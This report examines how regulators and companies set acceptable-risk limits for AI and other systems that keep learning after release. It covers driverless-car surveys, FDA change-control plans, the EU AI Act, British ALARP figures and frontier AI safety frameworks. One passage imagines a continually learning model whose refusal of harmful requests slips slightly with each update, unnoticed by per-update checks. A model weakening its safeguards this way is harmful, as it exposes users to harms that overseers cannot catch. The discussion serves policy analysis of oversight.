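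The third row complicates this because the actual death rate in China was about 90 times what half of the Chinese respondents said they would accept from human drivers, yet people there still travel by car. Either they put up with a risk they consider too high because they need to get around, or their answers to questions about tiny probabilities don't reliably show what they would tolerate. Compared with actual death rates, driverless cars would have to be 38 times safer in South Korea and 376 times safer in China. A regulator could quote a multiple of 4 or of 376 from the same Chinese answers, depending on the baseline.

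The calculation can also make a modest difference in opinion look large. Suppose every tenfold drop in risk leads another 20% of respondents to accept a technology, and acceptance is 13 percentage points lower for driverless cars than for human drivers at every level of risk. Driverless cars would then have to be 10^(13/20), or about 4.5, times safer to be accepted by as many people.

A 2018 news release about the Tianjin study, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent*, presented that figure as a condition for the cars to remain in use. Four times as safe does mean 75% fewer deaths, but a convenience sample from one city can't establish what the public everywhere will insist on. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers called the results of their single survey "not conclusive". The South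 Korean results have since made the finding more credible, although that sample wasn't representative either.

### Trust, framing and drivers' belief in themselves

Liu, Wang and Vincent tried to find out why people are stricter with driverless cars. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride, some with a human driver and the rest in a driverless car, and told both groups that the driver or car was as safe as the average human driver. The students who imagined the driverless car rated the risk of the trip as less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 10). They also reported less trust and more fear. An experiment with 273 South Korean students gave similar results.

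In both experiments, differences in trust statistically accounted for the lower acceptance of risk, while differences in fear didn't. Fear did help explain why the South Korean students were less willing to ride in the car. These results don't prove that more trust would make people accept more risk, because the researchers measured trust and acceptance at the same time and changed neither directly.

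In a final experiment, another 120 South Koreans read about a driverless taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk as acceptable as the earlier group had found the human driver's, and both groups' ratings averaged 4.6. Liu, Wang and Vincent take this as support for their estimate of four to five times. But they tested only cars that were equally safe or five times as safe, so people might have found a car that was twice as safe just as acceptable as the human driver.

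Framing can change these answers. The same car can be described as "five times as safe" or as causing "80% fewer deaths". Going from five to ten times as safe sounds like a huge improvement, but it only raises the reduction in deaths from 80% to 90%. The choice of comparison matters too, because the average human driver is a lower standard than a sober and attentive one. In the Chinese survey, however, expressing risk per person or per kilometre travelled gave similar multiples.

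People may also compare the car with themselves rather than with the average driver. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) examines the psychology behind extreme safety demands for driverless cars, including algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on automated decisions) and illusory superiority (people's tendency to overrate themselves). If a driver believes she has half as many crashes as the average driver, a car that is twice as safe as average seems no safer to her than her own driving. It would have to be four times as safe as the average driver to be twice as safe as she thinks she is.

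Drivers who think they are better than average aren't necessarily wrong. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has 11, the average is two, so nine of the ten are better than average. The belief is clearly mistaken only when far more than half of drivers place themselves in the safer half.

Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. In the taxi experiments, participants were passengers in both cases, so they weren't comparing the driverless car with their own driving. Of the 292 Chinese students, 207 had no driving experience, yet the group as a whole still accepted less risk from the driverless car.

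The public's demands conflict with RAND's argument for releasing imperfect cars early. Liu, Wang and Vincent reply that early crashes could turn people against the technology. They also concede that requiring cars to be four to five times as safe could deny them the experience they need to become that safe. They say their proposed levels of tolerable risk aren't meant for immediate use in regulation. The car in their questions had a fixed level of safety, so respondents didn't have to decide whether they would accept more deaths this year in return for fewer later, the choice that a system learning on public roads presents.

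### What experts say about thresholds for AI

Researchers have asked experts who should set the limits for advanced AI. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in September and October 2024 to take part in their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

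| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts worried most about conflicts of interest, and they agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold. They also wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a system had crossed one.

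When asked whose views should inform thresholds, respondents gave less weight to the people exposed to the risks than to academic institutions or AI companies. They rated academic institutions highest at 1.43, AI companies at 1.12, the individuals most affected by the risks at 1.04, and the general public at 0.66. Some cautioned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask the public how likely a model is to help someone attack a power grid, but a weaker reason not to ask how many blackouts people would tolerate in exchange for the model's benefits.

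The experts showed little enthusiasm for any particular way of justifying a risk threshold. Expert opinion, thresholds from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each averaged about 0.6, while Starr's approach, which bases thresholds on the risks people take in everyday life, averaged −0.02. The proposal that crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a system's release averaged 0.00, mainly because current estimates of risk are so unreliable. An average near zero can mean that most experts were indifferent or that they were evenly split.

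Experts disagreed most about whether the computing power used to train a model should define some of the thresholds. Those outside the private sector tended to agree that it should trigger closer scrutiny (0.79), while private-sector experts leaned slightly against this (−0.17). Private-sector experts were also less supportive of requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33 for the other experts).

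These comparisons may rest on very few people. All five private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report in this comparison are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that they may come from only 12 respondents.

The experts came mainly from a network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, along with AI researchers from leading institutions. Of those who gave a location, 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and that its questions may have implied that they are.

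The accompanying public consultation ran on an OECD website from late July to the start of October 2024, and 45 people responded, three of whom had also taken part in the expert survey. Respondents had to hear about the consultation, log in and write answers to open questions about AI risk thresholds, so their comments don't measure public opinion, though they are useful for finding arguments that the experts missed.

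The experts in the survey agreed that someone should check a system against its thresholds before release (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a new version comes out (1.30). For Cursor's Tab model, checking every new version would mean a check about every two hours. For a system that updates itself continuously, someone would first have to define what counts as a new version.

### Why preferences don't settle what may be imposed

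A survey can't produce a limit until someone decides what share of people must accept it, and the survey data can't determine which share is right. The figure of 0.5 deaths per million for driverless cars in China is the level that half of the respondents accepted. In the invented example where each tenfold drop in risk wins over another 20% of respondents, raising the required share from 50% to 80% would make the limit about 32 times stricter (10^(30/20)).

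The people who answer surveys may also not be the people at risk. Even if 90% of a city's residents like delivery robots, the robots could still block the way of wheelchair users. A customer who accepts the risk of a delivery robot accepts it mostly on behalf of pedestrians. Starr compared how much voluntary and involuntary risk people tolerate, but the difference also matters morally, because a skier has consented to the risk he takes, while a pedestrian hasn't consented to the risk from the robot.

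Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because ordinary cars also put pedestrians at risk, and a single objector could keep all of them off the road. Societies therefore impose some risks on people who would refuse them, and must justify this with something other than a poll, such as a fair vote, compensation for those harmed, or a share in the benefits. Liu, Wang and Vincent reach a similar view from their own results, and call the level of acceptable risk "a political matter".

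Surveys can still inform that decision. They can show that the people exposed to the risk have stronger objections than the customers, or that a promised benefit doesn't matter to them. If a system learns after deployment, researchers would have to repeat the surveys as it changes.

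## Rules for products that change after approval

Regulators have a problem similar to that of survey researchers, because a product that learns may soon differ from the one they approved. They can deal with this in three ways. They can approve one exact version and ask for a new application after every important change. They can approve any version that stays within stated limits. Or they can agree on a procedure with the manufacturer and let it release any version that passes.

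### American medical software

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally evaluated a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that wants to change the device significantly generally has to make a new submission.

In April 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper that distinguished locked algorithms, its term for frozen systems, from adaptive ones, which learn in use. Until then, the agency had cleared or approved only locked algorithms, according to Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019). MedTech Dive reported at the time that FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb thought relying on manufacturers' periodic updates might delay the benefits of adaptive software.

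The paper proposed that the FDA review a predetermined change plan together with the original product. Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) quotes the agency's admission that this approach "may require additional statutory authority to implement fully". Congress granted that authority in December 2022 for all kinds of medical devices. A manufacturer no longer needs a new submission for a change that follows an approved plan, provided the device remains safe and effective.

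The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. It issued guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission. The guidance isn't binding and manufacturers don't have to have a plan, but those that do must follow it. Under the December 2024 text, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *2024 FDA Guidance*, departing from a plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded". The FDA could then have the device seized.

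### How a change plan works

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors struggle to distinguish it from more than 200 related diseases and sometimes need a surgical biopsy to diagnose it. The FDA authorised the first version of Fibresolve in 2024, together with a plan for changing it. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* how the company used that plan to produce a second version.

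A plan begins by describing the modifications. Version 1 of Fibresolve used only the scan. The planned change added a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

A modification protocol then sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. IMVARIA could not test its model on patients whose data it had used for training. Version 2 had to detect more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of those without it. The company also had to show, with 95% confidence, that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on each measure. Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer must record any unresolved failure and not release the change.

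The last part is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. One risk for Fibresolve is that a hospital may not have measured a patient's lung capacity. About a tenth of the test patients had no such measurement, and for them the software uses version 1 instead.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Converted from percentages into patients, the results were as follows.

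| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, detected | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
| Patients without the disease, correctly cleared | 188 of 217 | 191 of 217 |

The versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. So the test doesn't show that version 2 is better, but the plan required only that it not be much worse.

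Such a rule could let a product decline slowly. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the version before it, five updates that each lost four percentage points might all pass, and detection would fall from 41% to 21%. The December 2024 guidance closes this gap by calling for each update to be compared with both the original version and the latest one. IMVARIA's minimum of 30% would also stop the decline.

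Another weakness of the test, which the guidance only partly addresses, is that IMVARIA's test patients come from records collected between 2005 and 2018. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but it can't show how well either version works on the patients and scanners of 2026. A manufacturer that tests many versions on the same patients is also more likely to find one that passes by luck. Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so a plan for a system in a changing environment should include new test patients.

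An FDA webinar from January 2025 illustrates a plan's limits with a hypothetical device that uses an imaging drug and highlights possible cancers for a doctor to examine. The plan lets the manufacturer make the software faster if its accuracy stays above a set level. A version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new submission, but a version for use with a different dose of the drug does, even if it tests well, because the plan doesn't mention that change. The FDA therefore approves a range of changes together with a process for testing them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise warns that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

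### Does any approved device learn in use?

Few manufacturers have a change plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 (5.4%) had a plan. The researchers think there must be unidentified barriers. One may be that many companies don't know what they will want to change in two years' time.

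The number of AI devices with predetermined change control plans is growing, at least in radiology. A preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or gave a level of decline that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may well contain both, since the FDA's guidance covers them, but a hospital that reads only the summary can't tell when the manufacturer would retrain the device.

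These plans mostly support periodic retraining. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA says it will also consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically. It suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for these updates, and asks them to specify how often they will happen and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. No authorised device appears to retrain a neural network on its own patients without human involvement.

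Products that learn in simpler ways have been on the market for some time. The iLet, an insulin pump that the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with only the user's body weight and adjusts its doses as it learns how much insulin that person needs. By the definition used here, it learns after deployment, and an overdose of insulin can kill. But a sensor measures the user's glucose every few minutes, and the pump can learn only how to dose one person. As with Lyft's matching system, the learning changes some estimates while the rule that uses them stays fixed. The FDA in effect approved a learning process, which it could do because that process can produce only a narrow range of behaviour.

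A diagnostic model that adapted to each hospital would be harder to approve, because each copy would need its own test, and a hospital might have only a few cases of a rare disease to test it on. In the Fibresolve study, only eight of the patients without a lung measurement had the disease, and the software detected five of them. With so few patients, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 86%.

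### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act directly addresses learning after deployment. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, credit scoring software, and many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any substantial modification.

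The same article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements as it changes. Like the FDA, the EU thus approves a range of changes and, to some extent, a process for staying within that range.

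*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be, and calls the FDA's plans the most developed model to follow. The level of detail matters because "detection may vary between 85% and 95%" is a range somebody can test, while "the system may adapt to local patients" would permit almost anything. For most high-risk systems that aren't part of a regulated product, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the company that writes the range also decides whether it is precise enough.

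Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, or reduce them as far as possible. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system makes its first 20 loans in a district where 5% of borrowers usually default, and by bad luck three of them do. The system estimates a default rate of 15% and stops lending there, so it receives no new data to correct the estimate. The bank could prevent this through exploration, which here means continuing to approve a few applicants at random, but some of those loans would fail. Article 15 leaves the bank to decide how many of them to make.

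Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, according to a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson on Mondaq. This monitoring could show that a system had left its approved range, but it wouldn't authorise any change. American law is less settled, and Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after sale.

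These rules have barely been tested. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, it will be unclear how wide a range European assessors will accept.

### Aircraft and cars

The AI Act leaves aircraft and cars largely to their own regulators, who are more cautious about learning in use. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which covers only models that have finished learning and are frozen at approval. In November 2025, the agency proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

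EASA thus approves a particular state of a system, though its ordinary rules for aircraft also include some approval of processes. The agency itself must approve major changes to a design, but an organisation whose procedures it has already approved may sign off minor ones, which have no appreciable effect on the aircraft's airworthiness. A manufacturer could hardly use this route for a flight controller that modified itself in flight, because somebody has to classify each change as major or minor before it takes effect.

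Cars get software updates far more often than aircraft do. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in Europe, Japan and many other countries, requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing updates. Before each update, the company must identify which vehicles will receive it, check that it is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects safety or anything the authorities approved. If it affects an approved feature, the company has to go back to the authority. The system's certificate lasts up to three years.

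The regulation lets manufacturers make routine updates under an approved process, but important updates still need approval of the resulting version. It also counts a change to a vehicle's configuration parameters as part of a software update. A car that adjusted its own driving policy every night would therefore arguably be updating its software, and its manufacturer would have to assess each new version before the car used it. This requirement rules out learning after deployment for anything that affects safety, but it still allows periodic retraining. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, due for a final vote in June 2026, would add audits of manufacturers' safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service.

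The United States doesn't apply these UN regulations. Carmakers there certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. Waymo reviews its own software before a release, and no federal agency approves each new version.

### When a language model needs a new assessment

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess their most powerful models for severe, large-scale risks before release. They must reassess a model if they have reason to think their earlier justification for releasing it no longer holds, for example because further training, new tools or more computing power per answer has materially changed what the model can do. If a company makes such a change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before users receive the changed model. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least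 every six months, with some exceptions.

This works well for distinct releases, but a model that learned continuously might never make a material change in any single update. Suppose it updates itself every two hours, and each update lowers the share of harmful requests it refuses by 0.01 percentage points. No test of reasonable size could detect one such update, but after six months the share would have fallen by more than 21 points. The six-monthly report would probably reveal the change, but only after users had had the weakened model for months. A limit on total drift since the last assessment, like the one the Oxford post proposes, would suit such a model better than a judgement about each update.

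Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, that rules based on what a model can do at release miss abilities it gains later, even if its parameters never change. One source of such gains is extra computing power while the model answers. A new technique for using this power let a version of Qwen with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Another source is the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw. Specialised data that the original developer never had can also help, sometimes as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

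Goemans and colleagues expect continual learning to add to the problem, but they discuss it in only a few sentences and present no experiments. Their main remedy for it is monitoring after release, and they concede that much depends on how developers implement the learning. They also want regulators to look at whole companies, the systems other firms build on a model, and the cloud services that run them.

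They consider two objections. The first is that the base model still limits what any added software can achieve, so it remains the best place to regulate. They reply that as base models improve, more people can reach dangerous abilities, even if the most advanced abilities stay limited to frontier models. The second is that their alternatives are premature, and they admit that some may prove impractical. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if responsibility moved from model developers to the firms that use their models. This conflict of interest doesn't invalidate their examples of later gains.

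A threshold fixed at release can fail to catch the changes a model makes by learning, as European rules on modified models show. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If a hospital's copy used 10²⁰ operations a day to learn from its work (an invented but generous figure), it would take about 90 years to reach that threshold, and the model could change greatly many times before then.

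### Who is liable for what a system learned?

Suppose a hospital buys a robot that carries supplies and learns from its rounds. Nurses step aside when they see it coming, so it learns to take one corner quickly. Three months later it takes the corner at the same speed and knocks down a visitor. The manufacturer designed how the robot learns, but the robot picked up this habit from the hospital's corridors and staff.

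In a column for the Indian newspaper Mint, the lawyer Rahul Matthan proposes that AI developers be required to build safeguards that survive continual learning. After that, whoever deploys the system, such as a hospital, would be strictly liable, which means paying for any harm it causes however careful they were. He compares developers to electricity companies, whose liability ends at the meter, while households are responsible for their own wiring and appliances. Matthan wants the liability to be heavy enough that nobody would use such a system carelessly.

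One good reason to put some of the burden on customers is that they choose what the system learns from. In one of Matthan's examples, a law firm that trained a model on its own work might make it exceptionally good at finding loopholes for criminals. The developer might never see the documents the firm used.

But the comparison with electricity fails because the developer's learning rule keeps operating after the customer takes over the product. If the robot's reward favors speed and ignores near misses, the robot will probably learn to rush corners in any hospital. Catastrophic forgetting also results from how a network trains, and a hospital can't inspect the parameters to see whether it has happened. Strict liability would give the hospital a strong reason to be careful but not the means. Matthan does make the developer responsible for safeguards that last, but a court would then have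 to decide whether the safeguards or the hospital had failed, which is the dispute that dividing liability at the meter was supposed to avoid.

The EU has chosen almost the opposite rule. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for a defect that arose after sale, but not if it came from software still under their control.

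The visitor could therefore probably claim against the robot's manufacturer, at least if the company could still update the robot. That might change if the hospital had retrained the robot itself, as Physical Intelligence now lets other companies do with its models. Under the directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as a manufacturer. Courts will have to decide whether ordinary use of a robot sold as able to learn can ever count as such a modification.

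If a fleet of robots in 50 hospitals shares one policy, the robot that hit the visitor may have learned to rush corners from nurses in another city. Matthan's rule would still make the hospital where the visitor was hit pay for the injury, while the directive would hold the company that pooled the robots' experience responsible. The directive's result seems better, since only the company could have tested the shared policy before sending it out.

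Either rule requires evidence of what the system learned and when. In its commentary, Browne Jacobson, which advises insurers, expects them to ask for records of which version was running and who approved each change, and perhaps to refuse cover to companies that don't monitor their systems. This is a forecast, so it may not come true. Even if it doesn't, neither side could show whether the robot learned to rush the corner while at the hospital or already had the habit when it arrived, unless someone had saved a copy of its policy on the day of delivery.

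## Who sets the limit of acceptable risk

A change plan sets out how a manufacturer will test an update, but somebody still has to decide how much risk the updated product may pose. In Britain's hazardous industries, a public regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), decides this and publishes its figures. It first published them in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Some people argued that public discussion would only provoke objections to things nobody was bothered about. HSE replied that many people were bothered and should have an accurate account of the risks.

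### Britain's three levels of risk

HSE divides risks into three regions, a scheme that its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces to a 1992 document on nuclear power. A risk is unacceptable if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a year, or a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and HSE doesn't usually ask for further reductions. Risks in between are tolerable, meaning that people will live with them for the benefits as long as somebody keeps them under control.

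Under a 1974 Act, employers must reduce even tolerable risks as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE follows the courts' interpretation of that phrase, under which the owner of a business weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't.

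Most cases are less clear. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry copy of HSE's own checklist, gives a test for them. A company need not take a safety measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The factor is at least 1 and rises with the size of the possible harm. For risks to the public, the figures used at the Sizewell inquiry ranged from 2 for low risks to 10 for high ones.

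Suppose a fleet of delivery robots gives each of a city's 200,000 residents a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying in a collision each year, so that it kills one person a year on average. The risk to each resident is a twentieth of the limit for the public and five times the broadly acceptable level, so it is tolerable. Better brakes would halve the risk for the five years that the robots last, preventing 2.5 deaths. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* put the value of preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so the benefit would be £2.5 million. If the brakes cost £6 million, they cost 2.4 times the benefit. The operator has to fit them if it is required to spend up to 3 times the benefit, but not if it is required to spend only up to twice the benefit.

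HSE stresses that the £1 million is neither the value of a real person's life nor compensation for losing it, and it considers higher values appropriate for risks that people especially dislike. Choosing the value and the factor therefore involves judgement, even when the arithmetic looks exact.

A limit on each person's risk can also allow many deaths in total. If every resident's risk were exactly 1 in 10,000, the robots would kill 20 people a year without exceeding anyone's limit. HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people at once, which should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. That limit would not apply to 20 separate deaths.

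Parliament imposed the duty, the courts defined it, HSE set the figures, and companies do the first calculation. The people exposed to the risk had a part in some of these decisions. In 2001, HSE described how it set limits for toxic substances at work. One committee assessed the science, and another weighed workers' health against the cost of protecting it. Both included representatives of employers and employees, and the public could comment on the proposals before they took effect.

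### Aviation's one in a billion

In American aviation, any failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where this figure comes from. Faults in aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents in every 10 million hours. Regulators wanted to improve on that, so they set a target of less than one for all systems together. They then assumed that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and gave each an equal share:

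10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The limit thus started from the accident record, a wish to do better and a round number of failures.

No manufacturer could confirm a failure rate of one per billion hours by flying. By the 3/p rule, that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. Engineers calculate the rate instead, and the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes a section on how to do so. For example, if two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

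The calculation holds only if the two systems fail independently. Two computers running the same neural network would make the same mistake at the same moment, so the second would add almost no protection against a bad policy. Aviation regulators don't apply these probabilities to design errors in ordinary software either. They require a more rigorous development process for software whose errors could do more harm.

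### Why these figures are hard to apply to AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed several industries and concluded that most regulators had copied their limits from elsewhere. That may be why so many rulebooks use a 1 in a million yearly risk of death. Regulators agree much less about large accidents. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. A regulator copying a limit for AI could justify almost any figure within that 100,000-fold range.

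The unit of exposure is also hard to choose. Aviation counts flight hours and the nuclear industry counts reactor-years, but chatbots have no obvious equivalent. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week with a chatbot, and each conversation had a one in a billion chance of causing a death, the chatbot would cause 26 deaths a year, even though one in a billion sounds like an extremely strict limit for one aircraft.

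A language model can also fail in far more ways than anyone can list, and a limit means little until somebody decides which harms count. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. Nobody could add up the dangers of a general-purpose model so easily. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting direct harms, including those caused by criminals who use the model, and leaving out indirect ones such as lost jobs, though they admit the distinction is not always clear.

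The benefits are just as hard to measure. Shipping regulators worked out how much benefit should justify one death by looking at aviation, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. But an AI company's revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery made with its model.

Even if everyone agreed on a limit, somebody would have to estimate the risk. Developers have little data from past accidents and a poor understanding of why their models fail. They know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them, so neither can estimate the risk well alone.

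Some regulators deliberately set stricter limits for disasters. The Dutch limit for nuclear plants allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted probability by a factor of 100. A bad update to a language model can harm many users at once, so the strictest limits on such a scale would apply. Risk estimates are also least reliable for accidents that large.

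Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the risk that AI adds, but find it unclear whether the baseline should be a world without AI or the systems already in use. For a system that updates itself, the baseline should include the last version that passed a full assessment, for the same reason that the FDA wants updates to medical software compared with the original version.

### Who decides for AI now

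The American standards agency NIST published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It explains how an organisation can manage risk but expressly doesn't prescribe how much to tolerate. The framework advises developers to stop when a system poses catastrophic risks and to resume only once they can manage them, but it doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe has to be.

The EU's AI Act is binding but hardly more specific. Article 9 requires that the residual risk of a high-risk system "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who makes that judgment. In practice, it will be the provider, which runs the risk management process, although a national authority could disagree later.

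Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models define their own criteria for acceptable risk. These are normally levels of capability, and a company may add estimates of risk. It must justify the criteria to the EU's AI Office and may not go ahead with a model that fails them. The European Commission can also restrict or recall a model. European officials can therefore reject a company's reasoning, but they haven't published a limit of their own.

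At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors, and most chose capability. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mainly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too lax, or too strict if criminals have no access to the model or face good defences.

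The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows who applies such thresholds inside a company. A group of employees reviews the evidence and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or somebody he appoints, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. The person who normally signs off on the risk is therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. He may not always choose revenue, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were expensive, but outsiders have no part in the decision.

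A company can also change its own limit. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible because a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, and then the least cautious competitor in effect sets the limit for all of them. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

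### What American laws and the White House accord require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets a threshold for severity but not for probability, so a developer that published a lax limit and kept to it could comply.

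New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on published frameworks and incident reports. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the final version dropped the ban. California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar ban in 2024. The two proposed bans came closest to setting a limit, though a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

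Federal measures deal mainly with access and oversight. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June order asks for a month's access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. That gives officials some time to test a model but doesn't set a limit on risk.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all this.

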